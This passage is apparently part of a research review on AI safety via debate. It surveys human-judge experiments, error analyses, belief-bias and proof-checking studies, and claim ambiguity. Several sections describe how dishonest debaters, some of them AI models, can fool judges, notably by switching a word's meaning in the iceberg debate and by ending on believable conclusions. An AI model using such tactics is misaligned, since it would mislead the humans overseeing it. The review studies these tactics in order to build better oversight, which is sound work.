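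In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) then added written rebuttals. The judges, chosen as the better half of a pool of 32, had five minutes per judgment and could abstain. They answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and quotes, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and rebuttals, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid better unless judges were 75% sure, about 13% of answers were wrong with or without the arguments.

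Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result was different. Their debaters had to defend their claims for as long as the judge wanted to continue, and the judge could ask questions. Their judges also couldn't look at the story, and a judge who can skim a story for five minutes may learn more from it than from two debaters who disagree about it.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, help narrow these explanations down. They also hid the story from the judges, but their debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. The debaters wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. Twenty-one human judges, selected from 30, made 953 judgments on 47 questions between December 2023 and January 2024. They were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. In a separate test, people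 who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so some wrong answers must have looked wrong even without evidence.

Judges in these debates were equally accurate whether they could ask questions after each round or only read a finished transcript of three rounds. The chance to ask questions is therefore unlikely to explain why Parrish and colleagues found no benefit. The hidden story is a more likely explanation, although the debaters, the judges and the number of rounds also differed.

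The experiments also differed in what they tested. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the text and the quotes, while the later experiments tested whether a second adviser helps someone who has neither. None of the later human judges saw the quotes without the arguments, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the debating and how much from having two opposing people choose the evidence.

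The choice of quotes may matter more than the arguments about them. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, it was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with quotes and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotes. If this is right, human judges may be good at weighing passages that two opponents have picked out, but get less from the accompanying explanations.

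### Missed points and missing evidence

A wrong verdict can mean that the judge misjudged something they were shown, or that nobody showed them the decisive evidence. Only the first kind of error matters for leaf claims. Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies with wrong verdicts.

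Judges got 24 of the 154 human debates wrong. In nine of the 24 (38%), the judge missed a clear argument by the honest side. In seven (29%), the dishonest side exploited a false intuition, and in four (17%), the judge misread the question. A debate could have more than one of these problems, so between nine and 20 debates had at least one, or 6% to 13% of all the human debates.

The lower figure may be closer to the number of real misjudgments, because a judge who follows a false intuition when neither side has produced good evidence is guessing rather than misjudging what is on the page.

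Missing evidence was at least as common. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest side left out an important passage or argument. In a third, which may overlap with these, the judge ended the debate after one round or right after switching sides, so nobody could respond to the judge's reasoning. In 13%, the question was faulty.

The debate about "The Avenger" shows how these causes can combine. The question was whether Robert, a superhuman designed to be purely logical, felt anything about killing another character. The honest side quoted "A tear was trickling down my cheek". The judge found this side's argument weak, expected no useful reply, and ended the debate after one round with 70% confidence in the wrong answer. The judge arguably already had the decisive evidence, but another round would have let the honest side point out that a purely logical being wouldn't cry.

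Khan and colleagues analyzed their 161 wrong verdicts in a similar way. The table converts both sets of labels into shares of all sessions, including those that ended correctly, so debate and consultancy can be compared directly. A dash means the researchers did not use the label for those sessions.

| Cause of a wrong verdict | Michael and colleagues, debates | Michael and colleagues, consultancies | Khan and colleagues, debates | Khan and colleagues, consultancies |
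|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 6% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 5% | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| Judge misread the question | 3% | 1% | – | – |
| Honest side used its evidence badly | 7% | 5% | 8% | 3% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 14% | – | 16% |

In both experiments, inattention spoiled similar shares of debates and consultancies. The big difference is in the last row. Having an opponent seems to have helped mainly by getting evidence in front of the judge, and there is little sign that it made judges read more carefully. The numbers are small, particularly for Michael and colleagues, and other readers might have labelled some sessions differently.

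This is partly good news for debate, because better debaters should leave out less evidence. But the ten-point advantage over consultancy shouldn't count as evidence that people judge disputed points better when two sides argue about them, because the judges in debates may have had better material to judge.

Khan and colleagues also found errors that better debaters might not fix. In 26% of the debates that judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14% it depended on large inferences beyond the text. The evidence may be too scattered to fit in a short quote, as it was in Ebert's review.

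### How far the results have aged

In 2023, GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When it acted as a dishonest consultant for Michael and colleagues, judges found the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it was honest. About a third of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. Accuracy was 78% in AI debates and 80% in AI consultancies, so having an opponent made no clear difference. A few months later, with a newer model and better selection of arguments, Khan and colleagues found a ten-point advantage for debate over consultancy, the same as Michael and colleagues had found with human debaters. The results for AI debaters depend on how good the debaters are, so neither set of figures, both from long-superseded systems, describes current ones.

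Follow-up studies on the same reading test replaced the human judges with language models. Samuel Arnesen led *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), in which a model judge answered 82.5% of easy questions and 65.7% of hard ones correctly after a debate. A model also judged the debates in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). These results may not carry over to people. When Khan and colleagues tried two weaker debaters, model judges rated one as far more persuasive than the other, but human judges were about equally accurate with both.

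Some recent experiments use human judges without hiding a text from them. The debates in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* were about COVID-19, a topic on which the judges already held beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people without expertise in the subject judged debates between copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers relied on the model's greater general ability to create the gap between debater and judge.

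The most recent comparison of human judges in hidden-text debate and consultancy appears to date from the winter of 2023–24. The closest recent study is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), in which 369 people each judged one AI debate about a detective story they hadn't read. It compared ordinary debates with debates in which one side used a rhetorical trick, but did not compare debate with consultancy.

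*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews this work and still describes experiments with people as a key need. It also notes that debate did not significantly outperform asking a model judge the question directly when nothing was hidden from the judge. Hidden-text studies may therefore favour debate, because the judge is missing something that a debater can supply in a sentence or two. A real expert might also reason better than the judge, and a quote can't make up for that difference.

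### From a whole question to a leaf claim

All these percentages are for verdicts on whole questions, not single leaf claims. We have to infer how often people would judge a leaf claim correctly, and the estimate depends heavily on our assumptions.

The 84% accuracy in human debates is compatible with both poor and fairly good judgment of leaf claims. Suppose that each debate depends on one point, and that a judge who can't settle it tosses a coin. Judges would then have settled the point in 68% of debates and guessed correctly in another 16%. Now suppose that a correct verdict requires the judge to be right about three separate points, with independent errors and no lucky guesses. Judges would then have been right about each point 94% of the time (the cube root of 0.84).

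The error labels suggest that the higher figure is closer to the truth. In at most 20 of the 154 human debates, the judge reached the wrong verdict after missing an argument, following a false intuition or misreading the question. In at least 87% of debates, none of these failures led to a wrong verdict. But the count leaves out any such failures in debates the judge got right, because Michael and colleagues labelled only the mistaken sessions.

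The successful debate about Pashkov included a kind of failure that went uncounted. The judge first leaned towards the wrong answer, partly because the honest side "didn't mention arms at all". But the honest debater had quoted a sentence about "a cache of small arms" in the opening statement. The debater protested, and the judge apologised and later reached the correct verdict. A ruling on that one point after the first round would have been wrong, even though the judge only had to read the quote to settle it.

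Judges ruling on a single leaf would have only one claim and a few quotes to read, so they should miss less. Inattention was among the most common causes of error in both experiments. But they would also see less of the surrounding story. A judge who had to decide only whether Pashkov's remark to the Cubans revealed his motive might never hear about the invoice in the car. Whether the narrower task is easier therefore depends on whether the debaters can put everything relevant into the last exchange.

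Researchers could use the same stories to measure directly how often a judge who sees only the quotes gets the final claim right. They could end each debate on one disputed claim, such as "Pashkov meant what he told the Cubans", have the judge rule on it, and compare the ruling with the verdict of people who had read the whole story. Ought's experiments with film reviews came closer to this test, because each judge ruled on a single step.

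## How well people judge a single step of reasoning

The experiment with film reviews that Ought published in 2020 is the closest thing to a direct test of leaf judgments. Each judgment covered a single step of an argument. Judges either estimated how likely a subclaim was, given a few quotes, or assumed that several subclaims were true and estimated how likely that made the main claim.

### Ought's experiment with isolated steps

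For each review, an Ought employee wrote a claim and had to be at least 90% sure either that it was true or that it was false. The employee then argued for the claim, even if it was false, while another reader picked the opposing quotes. The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, in three versions: the claim alone, the claim with quotes, and the claim with a layer of subclaims between it and the quotes. The researchers collected 2,722 judgments across the three versions.

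The researchers combined these judgments using their strict "weakest-link" rule, under which a claim fails if any one step fails. A step passed if the judges' estimate exceeded some threshold, but the judges of a step rarely agreed, so the researchers also had to choose whose estimate to use, such as the median judge's or the most sceptical judge's.

Ought chose its settings after seeing the data. For trees with subclaims, it got the best results by failing a step if roughly the most sceptical of the step's judges gave it less than a 23% chance. With this rule, Ought accepted 10 of the 24 true claims (a recall of 42%) and one of the 25 false ones, so 91% of the accepted claims were true. Overall, 69% of the verdicts were right, compared with 51% if Ought had rejected every claim.

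Some of the 69% is probably luck in the choice of settings, since other settings gave accuracies between 55% and 67%. Judges who saw only the claims did no better than chance, getting 20 of 51 right, yet the same fitting procedure produced a setting that scored 55% on those too. The version with quotes but no subclaims reached 65%, so it isn't clear that adding subclaims helped.

We can't work out an individual judge's error rate from these figures. Each tree received about 32 judgments, and under the best settings a single very sceptical judgment could make it fail. If judges were that sceptical of sound steps only 2.7% of the time, independently of each other, 58% of true claims would still fail (1 − 0.973^32), which matches the result. Ought also had no correct answers for the individual steps. The researchers knew whether the expert believed a subclaim, but a true subclaim can be supported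 by poor quotes.

The false claims allow a rough estimate of how often judges miss a bad step, since a false claim must have at least one in its tree. A more moderate rule failed a step if about a quarter of its judges gave it less than a 50% chance. Under that rule, nine of the 25 false claims still passed at every step, so the judges together missed the bad step in at least 36% of the false trees. The researchers later decided that three of the nine claims weren't necessarily false, which would bring the figure closer to a quarter. The figure could also be higher than 36%, because judges may have rejected some false claims by objecting to a good step.

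Judges of the same step often gave very different estimates, which Ought took as a sign that the instructions weren't clear enough. Judges also leaned towards "true", with an average estimate above 50% for most steps, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Nearly every judge gave a high estimate for some of the true claims, but there was no false claim that nearly every judge rated low. The median estimate for the claims alone was 50%, so judges weren't inclined to believe them before seeing any support. Even bad support seems to have been enough to raise their estimates. In a debate, this tendency would help a debater who needs the judge to accept a false leaf.

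### Noticing evidence that isn't there

One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The tree offered four subclaims in support:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes the film's politically charged reception.
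- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The judges overlooked a gap that is easy to miss on a quick read, which is that none of the four subclaims connects the reviewer's excitement to the political statement. Someone can be excited that a political film is spreading without caring about its politics, and this reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic take on history.

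The judges didn't need the review to notice the gap, because the step itself was incomplete. But they had to work out what a fifth subclaim needed to establish, which is harder than checking four sentences on a screen. The other reader couldn't help them, because Ought allowed only quotes as rebuttals, and nobody could show a gap in the argument by quoting the review. In a debate, Bob could explain the problem in one sentence. The researchers suggested allowing such explanations but hadn't tested them.

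Missing evidence contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances, and overly complex steps also contributed to eight, with seven trees having both problems. Ambiguous or figurative language contributed to three, including the tree about the immature activists, and badly chosen rebuttals to two. A defender of debate could reasonably reply that these steps weren't really leaves and that the debaters should have split them further. The claim about the ban would split easily into the claim that the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading and the claim that its political statement is the reason. A judge who saw only the second claim would probably ask for evidence. But under a weakest-link rule, each extra step also gives judges another chance to reject a true claim.

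The same moderate rule rejected 12 of the 24 true claims, and the judges were often not to blame. Mistakes by the people who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of these rejections, and in six the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One review, for example, described at length how a character named Ruth suffers through other people's rudeness until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole showed that the reviewer liked the film, but no single sentence did, so a judge who saw only a few short quotes had good reason to hesitate.

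These claims were also fairly favourable. The people who wrote them built the trees, had instructions to pick claims that suited the format, and knew what the experiment was for. A judge needed only a short inference to get from the text to the claim.

### When the conclusion sounds true

The film judges had no prior opinion about the claims. People who do have one find it hard to judge the reasoning separately, which is the belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues. Psychologists usually study it with syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They ask people whether the conclusion follows from the premises, regardless of whether they believe the conclusion.

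*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes a classic 1983 experiment in which people judged conclusions drawn from premises such as "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive." People accepted the valid conclusion that some cigarettes are not addictive only 46% of the time, but they accepted the invalid conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes 92% of the time. The second conclusion is invalid because both premises could be true in a world where expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things, and in that world every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

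When the premises were changed so that the believable conclusion did follow, people accepted it 92% of the time, the same rate as when it didn't. They accepted the unbelievable conclusion only 8% of the time when it didn't follow. On an equal mix of the four arguments, they would have been right about 60% of the time.

Psychologists long thought that people reason less well about conclusions they already believe. Trippas and colleagues questioned this after reanalysing 22 studies with 993 participants. Overall, people told valid from invalid arguments about equally well whether or not they believed the conclusion, although this varied with their reasoning ability. A believable conclusion mainly made them readier to answer "valid". If the same is true of debate judges, a dishonest debater can end on a step whose conclusion they find believable instead of trying to confuse them, because they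 will accept weaker reasoning for it. This helps only one side, since the two sides defend opposite conclusions.

The bias should matter less when the judge has no opinion about the conclusion. For example, Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about left adjoints. A judge who has never heard of left adjoints may therefore follow the logic better.

Discussing an argument in a group doesn't reliably help people judge whether it is valid. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso gave eight syllogisms to 239 students in Argentina, who worked alone or in groups of three to five (*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, 2024). Groups judged 81% of the valid arguments correctly, compared with 68% for individuals. But on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, groups were right only about half the time, compared with 61% for individuals. A second study, with 115 students, found no significant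 difference between groups and individuals on these invalid arguments.

Nobody in these studies had an opponent to describe a world where cigarettes are expensive, so judges in a debate might do better. Just looking again might not help. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) asked people the same everyday questions about cause and effect twice, and a wrong answer the first time made a wrong answer the second time more likely by a factor of 3.84. Pure inattention or guessing wouldn't produce that pattern.

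### Mathematicians and short proofs

Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that mathematicians, who check inferences for a living, agree less often on whether a proof is valid than many writers on mathematics education have assumed. Across two small studies, 20 mathematicians each read two short arguments from elementary number theory. Annie and John Selden, who had both published mathematical research, had earlier picked one as transparently valid and the other as invalid. Fourteen of the 20 accepted the valid argument and 12 rejected the invalid one, so 26 of the 40 verdicts (65%) matched the Seldens'.

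Some of the other 14 verdicts may not be mistakes, since mathematicians may have different standards. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians whether a short calculus proof was valid. The proof swaps the order of a limit and an integral, which is not allowed in general. The swap works in this case, but the proof doesn't explain why. Twenty-nine called the proof valid and 80 called it invalid. Applied mathematicians accepted it much more often than pure mathematicians (50% against 17%).

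The researchers then told everyone about the swap and asked whether it was a reasonable objection. Over 80% said it was, but 24 of the 29 who had accepted the proof still didn't think it made the proof invalid. This is a problem for debate, because Bob can find the gap, explain it clearly and get the judge to agree that it exists, and the judge may still rule for Alice. The disagreement is about how much a proof may leave out. Developers could reduce it by telling judges what standard to apply, but this wouldn't help a judge who can't follow the objection.

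Mathematicians may also disagree mainly about unusual arguments. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who disagreed about a visual proof and a computer-assisted one but strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid. This is better evidence that mathematicians rarely reject good proofs than that they rarely accept bad ones.

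Experts often check a doubtful step informally. In one of the two small studies, eight mathematicians were unsure about a statement in a proof 77 times. They proved the statement themselves 15 times, sketched an argument for it 33 times, and tried examples 19 times, usually only a few and sometimes just one. Weber and colleagues note that this can't make them certain, but it is a sensible way to read a colleague's work. Six of the eight also said that who wrote a proof would affect how they read it. One said he would work harder to justify an odd step from a friend than from a student. A judge can't rely on that kind of trust in a debate, where one side may have picked a false statement because it holds for the first few examples anyone would try.

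Students do considerably worse. Weber (2008) reports that eight undergraduates did no better than chance when the Seldens asked them to judge proofs that a number is divisible by 3 if its square is. They improved when the interviewers' questions prompted them to reconsider. In another study, six of 13 mathematics students rejected a flawed proof, but only two of the six had a legitimate mathematical reason, so counting correct verdicts alone would overstate how well the students judged the proof.

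Experts may do better partly because they look for what is missing. According to a reading-group summary of Inglis and Alcock's *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), eye-tracking showed that mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines about 50% more than undergraduates did, especially where one line needed an unstated justification to follow from another. The undergraduates spent more of their time on the formulas. The film judges made a similar mistake when they checked the sentences but missed the gap between them and the conclusion.

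### Finding errors in AI reasoning

In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it, and most of the problems were at high-school level. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time.

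The error rate is probably higher than that average for flawed proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error, and 57% of the proofs were incorrect. If every disagreement arose this way, and the errors were again independent, each judge missed the flaw in about 9% of the incorrect proofs. Both estimates leave out flaws that are hard for everyone to see. The judges also had help. They could abstain, had an official solution for many problems, and later received an AI-written list of possible flaws. But they had to search a whole proof for the error, whereas in a debate the opponent might point it out.

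Agreement is lower on harder mathematics. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level proofs, several people graded AI answers to 18 questions. They agreed 94% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 67% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic, where random guessing would give 50%. The usual graders know their own questions better than these extra graders did, so they may be more reliable. In *GTBench* (2026), experts marking graduate-level proofs in graph theory reached kappas between 0.48 and 0.77.

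People agree more when they label individual steps of easier material. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), three people marked the errors in each step of AI solutions to puzzles, and each pair agreed on 89% to 93% of their labels. Their instructions told them to mark an error whenever they were unsure, which can raise agreement on borderline cases without making anyone better at spotting errors. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025), annotators had 11 written guidelines and reached an average kappa of 0.82, but on only ten chains of reasoning. These studies suggest that clear instructions and small steps can reduce the kind of disagreement that Ought found, though in neither study was anyone trying to make the annotators accept a bad step.

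### Judging a critique instead of an answer

Debate also relies on objections being easier to judge than answers, and on replies to objections being easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates, most of them experienced data annotators. On multiple-choice school mathematics questions, people working alone were right 66% of the time. Accuracy was 83% for people who saw two other people's worked answers, and 91% for people who also saw two critiques of those answers. It rose in the same order on four other kinds of task.

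However, later judges could draw on more people's work, so some improvement was to be expected. Wen and colleagues therefore compared them with majority votes that took about the same total effort. Judging critiques scored zero to four percentage points higher than a vote among people who had judged only answers, a difference of fewer than three of the 64 questions in each task.

The researchers then chose harder questions and replaced the human answers and critiques with ones from two AI models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B. The table shows how often people picked the right answer.

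| Task and AI model | Working alone | With two AI answers | With critiques added | With critiques of the critiques added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Seeing two AI answers helped people a lot, and they then scored two to seven points higher than the models' own answers. Adding critiques helped in three of the four cases, but adding another layer made people less accurate in three of the four. If these tasks also had 64 questions each, the changes from that last layer amount to one to five questions and could easily be chance. Even so, they give little support to the idea that judging keeps getting easier with every exchange.

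The people in this experiment also had a different job from a judge in a recursive debate, because at every level they saw all the earlier material and answered the original question. Their task grew longer instead of narrowing to one disputed step. The critics had no side to defend, so their wrong critiques were honest mistakes. When both answers were wrong, nobody had the job of arguing for the right one.

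## Whether an atomic claim has only one meaning

The leaf claim "Expedited service takes two weeks" is very short, but it doesn't specify which country's passport office provides the service, whether two weeks is the average or the maximum, whether the figure holds during the summer rush, or how much proof a judge should ask for. Two judges could therefore disagree about it without either getting a fact wrong. One might accept it because the office's website gives that figure, and the other might reject it because several recent applicants waited three weeks.

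Splitting a text into atomic claims separates its assertions, but someone still has to decide what each one means, often without the surrounding text that would help. Song and colleagues' annotators had trouble interpreting "could" and "can", and Ought's judges had trouble with a short quote from a film review that had two plausible readings.

### Claims made from real questions

In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) started with yes-or-no questions people had typed into a search engine. Workers rewrote them as about 11,000 claims. Other workers read short sections of Wikipedia and marked whether each section supported the claim, refuted it or did neither.

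One claim was that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. According to Wikipedia, the sweet kind has added basil, so the verdict depends on how similar two sausages must be to count as the same. For 15% of the claims, one section supported the claim and another refuted it, usually because the answer varied with place or time, as with "The legal drinking age is 18", which is true in the UK but false in the US.

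The workers who read a section all gave it the same label in 63,201 cases. In 20,366 cases, some saw support where others saw no evidence either way. Workers split between refutation and no evidence in 10,778 cases, and between support and refutation in 6,248. Between 24% and 37% of the sections drew mixed labels, depending on how far these counts overlap. About one disagreement in six was over whether the section supported or refuted the claim, and the rest were over whether the text was strong enough to count as evidence at all.

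Carelessness explains only part of this. Thorne and colleagues reviewed more than 12,000 pieces of work and found that workers had broken the instructions in 3.2% of them, not counting differences of opinion. If five people each worked on a section and independently broke the instructions at that rate, only about 15% of sections would contain a violation.

The published version of this dataset, AmbiFC, separates the labels by how certain the workers felt. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) reports the workers' agreement as alpha, a statistic on the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.55 where workers felt certain and 0.21 where they did not.

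Metropolitansky and Larson found the same pattern. They took 560 claims from AI answers about the news and had five people, one of them a researcher on the project, check each claim against a set of articles. Alpha was 0.49 overall, 0.68 on the 56% of claims where nobody reported uncertainty, and 0.38 on the rest. The annotators had passed a screening test, and they had a label for claims that either had conflicting sources or were true on one reading and false on another, with neither reading clearly better. That label made up only 1.6% of their labels.

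A judge's uncertainty is therefore a useful but crude warning. It would have flagged nearly half of these claims without showing whether the wording or the evidence was the problem, and people also disagreed about claims it would not have flagged.

Judges agree much more on some claims. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) had three linguistics students check claims from chatbot conversations against a reference text, and their agreement reached an alpha of 0.83. The students had a separate label for opinions and other subjective statements, and gave it to about a quarter of the 888 claims. That probably helped, since they didn't have to call an opinion true or unsupported. But they could also edit the claims, and Lewis and colleagues measured agreement only where the students' wordings matched closely, so claims that the students understood differently may have dropped out of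 the comparison.

The questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) came with factual values that the researchers had already retrieved. Two people checked 200 question pairs for ambiguity. One found it in 2.0% of the pairs and the other in 1.5%, and they agreed on 98.5% of them. So it is possible to write claims that nearly everyone reads the same way, at least when the answer is a number or a name that somebody has looked up.

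### Doctors who went on disagreeing

Clarifying a claim doesn't always lead people to agree on it. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), Joseph, Chen and colleagues studied health claims from Reddit. They gave five clinical experts the original post and ten clinical trial summaries for each claim, and specified the patients, treatment and outcome it concerned. Over three rounds, the experts spent four hours in meetings discussing their disagreements, and the researchers revised the instructions.

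In the final round, kappa for the overall verdict was still only 0.12. That figure is hard to interpret because the round had only five claims, and the experts unanimously judged the trials irrelevant to three of them. When one label dominates like this, kappa can be low even if agreement is high. It follows from these figures that pairs of experts gave the same verdict about 70% of the time overall, but only about a quarter of the time on the two claims that divided them.

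One claim was that certain herbs help with "regulating the cycle". The post behind it came from someone whose ADHD medication seemed to stop working late in each menstrual cycle. Some experts took "regulating" to mean easing symptoms, and others took it to mean skipping periods. The experts also thought the poster was wrong that the cycle affected the medication, but they disagreed about whether a verdict on the herbs should take that into account, and defining "regulating" would not have resolved that disagreement.

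Another claim was that pineapple juice is good for sinus problems. Suppose the poster meant relief within a few days, which would make the claim false. Joseph and colleagues explain that one expert might still call this a minor inaccuracy, since the juice may help slowly, while another might call it a serious falsehood that could lead someone to skip proper treatment. Both would agree on what the claim means and what effect to expect from the juice, but differ on how wrong a claim must be to count as refuted.

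### Telling a mistake from a fair disagreement

If two judges give different verdicts on a claim, at least one of them may have made a mistake, or the claim may allow both verdicts. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) distinguish between careless labels, unclear instructions, and legitimate disagreement about what a text means. Their example is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. Judges could not settle this by reading more carefully, but instructions that define a sandwich could settle it.

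Asking people for their reasons is the most direct way to tell ambiguity from plain disagreement. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), clinicians reviewed labels that language models had produced when matching patients to clinical trials. If a clinician disagreed with a label but wrote that the reading behind it was defensible, the researchers marked the case as ambiguous. Agreement was 81.3% if each ambiguous case counted as half an agreement and 96.9% if it counted as a full one. These figures imply that about 31% of the cases were ambiguous and only about 3% were plain disagreements. The method depends on reviewers being willing to say when a reading is not defensible.

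Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied textual inference, in which people read a passage and judge whether a second sentence follows from it. According to *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), they collected roughly 19,840 judgments, with 50 people per item, and showed that the disagreements were reproducible, which random slips would not be. Bowman and Dahl report that 20% of the examples were significantly ambiguous, even though the five source datasets had a reputation for high agreement.

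A large split doesn't prove that a claim is ambiguous, however. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes sentences such as "she began the book", where the reader has to supply a verb such as "reading". People disagreed about what these sentences implied, although usually only one label was correct. Agreement doesn't prove that a claim has only one meaning, either. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), 82 of 100 people took an advance in technology to imply an advance in electronics, although technology includes more than electronics. In a debate, an opponent could pick the reading that most judges didn't think of.

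Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helps show why people disagree. A split vote can mean that people understood the claim in two ways, or that they all understood it the same way and found it borderline. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people rated how likely a conclusion was, and the ratings for almost every item clustered around a single value. People seem to have read those items the same way but weighed them somewhat differently, so averaging the ratings is sensible. If the ratings formed two clusters, one for each reading, the average would not represent either.

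Researchers can ask people directly whether a sentence is ambiguous. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) found that individual workers can recognise ambiguity, and that ambiguity explains much of the variation in their labels. This is encouraging for debate, since a judge who notices two readings can at least ask which one the debater meant.

### When a debater changes what a word means

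The ambiguity in all these studies was accidental, but in OpenAI's 2019 physics debates, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, the person choosing the words wanted to win. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. To stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions, they made each round focus on one narrow claim. The dishonest debaters then dodged by changing what their claims meant.

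One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. Suppose Alice is dishonest. She argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. Her argument has two steps:

- The iceberg's displacement increases.
- If the iceberg's displacement increases, the tub overflows.

If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, the first step is false, because the total displacement doesn't change, though the second step is valid. If it means only the ice, the first step is true, because more of the ice is now under water, but the second step doesn't follow, because the air had already displaced the water that the ice newly displaces. Alice says she meant only the ice when Bob attacks the first step, and the ice and air together when he attacks the second.

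The judge might rule correctly on whichever step is challenged, given what Alice says she meant, and her false conclusion would stand either way. No measure of how often judges get single claims right would reveal this failure. Annotators in a fact-checking study may choose different readings, but none of them changes the reading after seeing which part of an argument is under attack.

Bob can try to explain the trick, but his objections in a round are limited to 250 characters, and Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't reliably work. They expected the problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar than displacement. The judge can't simply rule against vague debaters, because an honest debater with 250 characters will be vague too. When one dishonest debater was asked about ice of varying density, he stalled by asking what "varying" meant, a question an honest debater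 might well have asked.

Narrowing an argument to a leaf claim makes the claim easy to judge but also easier to misuse. Barnes and colleagues expected that separating a small piece of an argument from its context would introduce a lot of ambiguity, so they let the judge look back at earlier rounds. Looking back uses up some of the time that narrowing was supposed to save.

### Questioning an earlier copy of the debater

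Barnes and colleagues' main remedy was cross-examination. Whenever Alice makes a statement, the system saves a copy of her at that moment. Bob can later ask the copy what the statement meant and show the answer to the judge. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument Bob went on to attack, so it can't choose the meaning that best answers his attack.

In the iceberg debate, Bob asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, Bob attacks the second step, and if it includes the air, he attacks the first. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers Bob chooses to quote.

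In another example from Barnes and colleagues, Alice, the dishonest debater, falsely claims that there are five primes up to 10. She supports this with the claim that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, 5 and 7, but she has counted 5 twice, because it also belongs to the lower part of the range. If "between" excludes 5, there is only one. Cross-examination forces Alice to choose, and she excludes 5, which makes her claim false and very easy to judge.

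In theory, cross-examination makes debate more powerful. With it, debaters with unlimited computing power could settle any problem whose solution a computer can check in exponential time, a class called NEXP that is at least as large as PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in several practice debates, but they didn't report how much it changed judges' accuracy.

Barnes and colleagues acknowledged gaps in the rules. Alice may give answers too evasive to contradict anything, though Bob can quote the evasion when she tries to rely on the point. The rules also encourage a debater to be unpredictable to her opponent while staying consistent with her own copies. Barnes and colleagues thought that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, and that this could make training unstable.

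The proposed rules also create a problem for honest debaters. A debater may put the same question to a copy about ten times and show the judge whichever answer looks worst. If an honest copy gives a muddled answer 5% of the time, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one. The judge then has to decide whether the answer exposes a lie or is just a slip.

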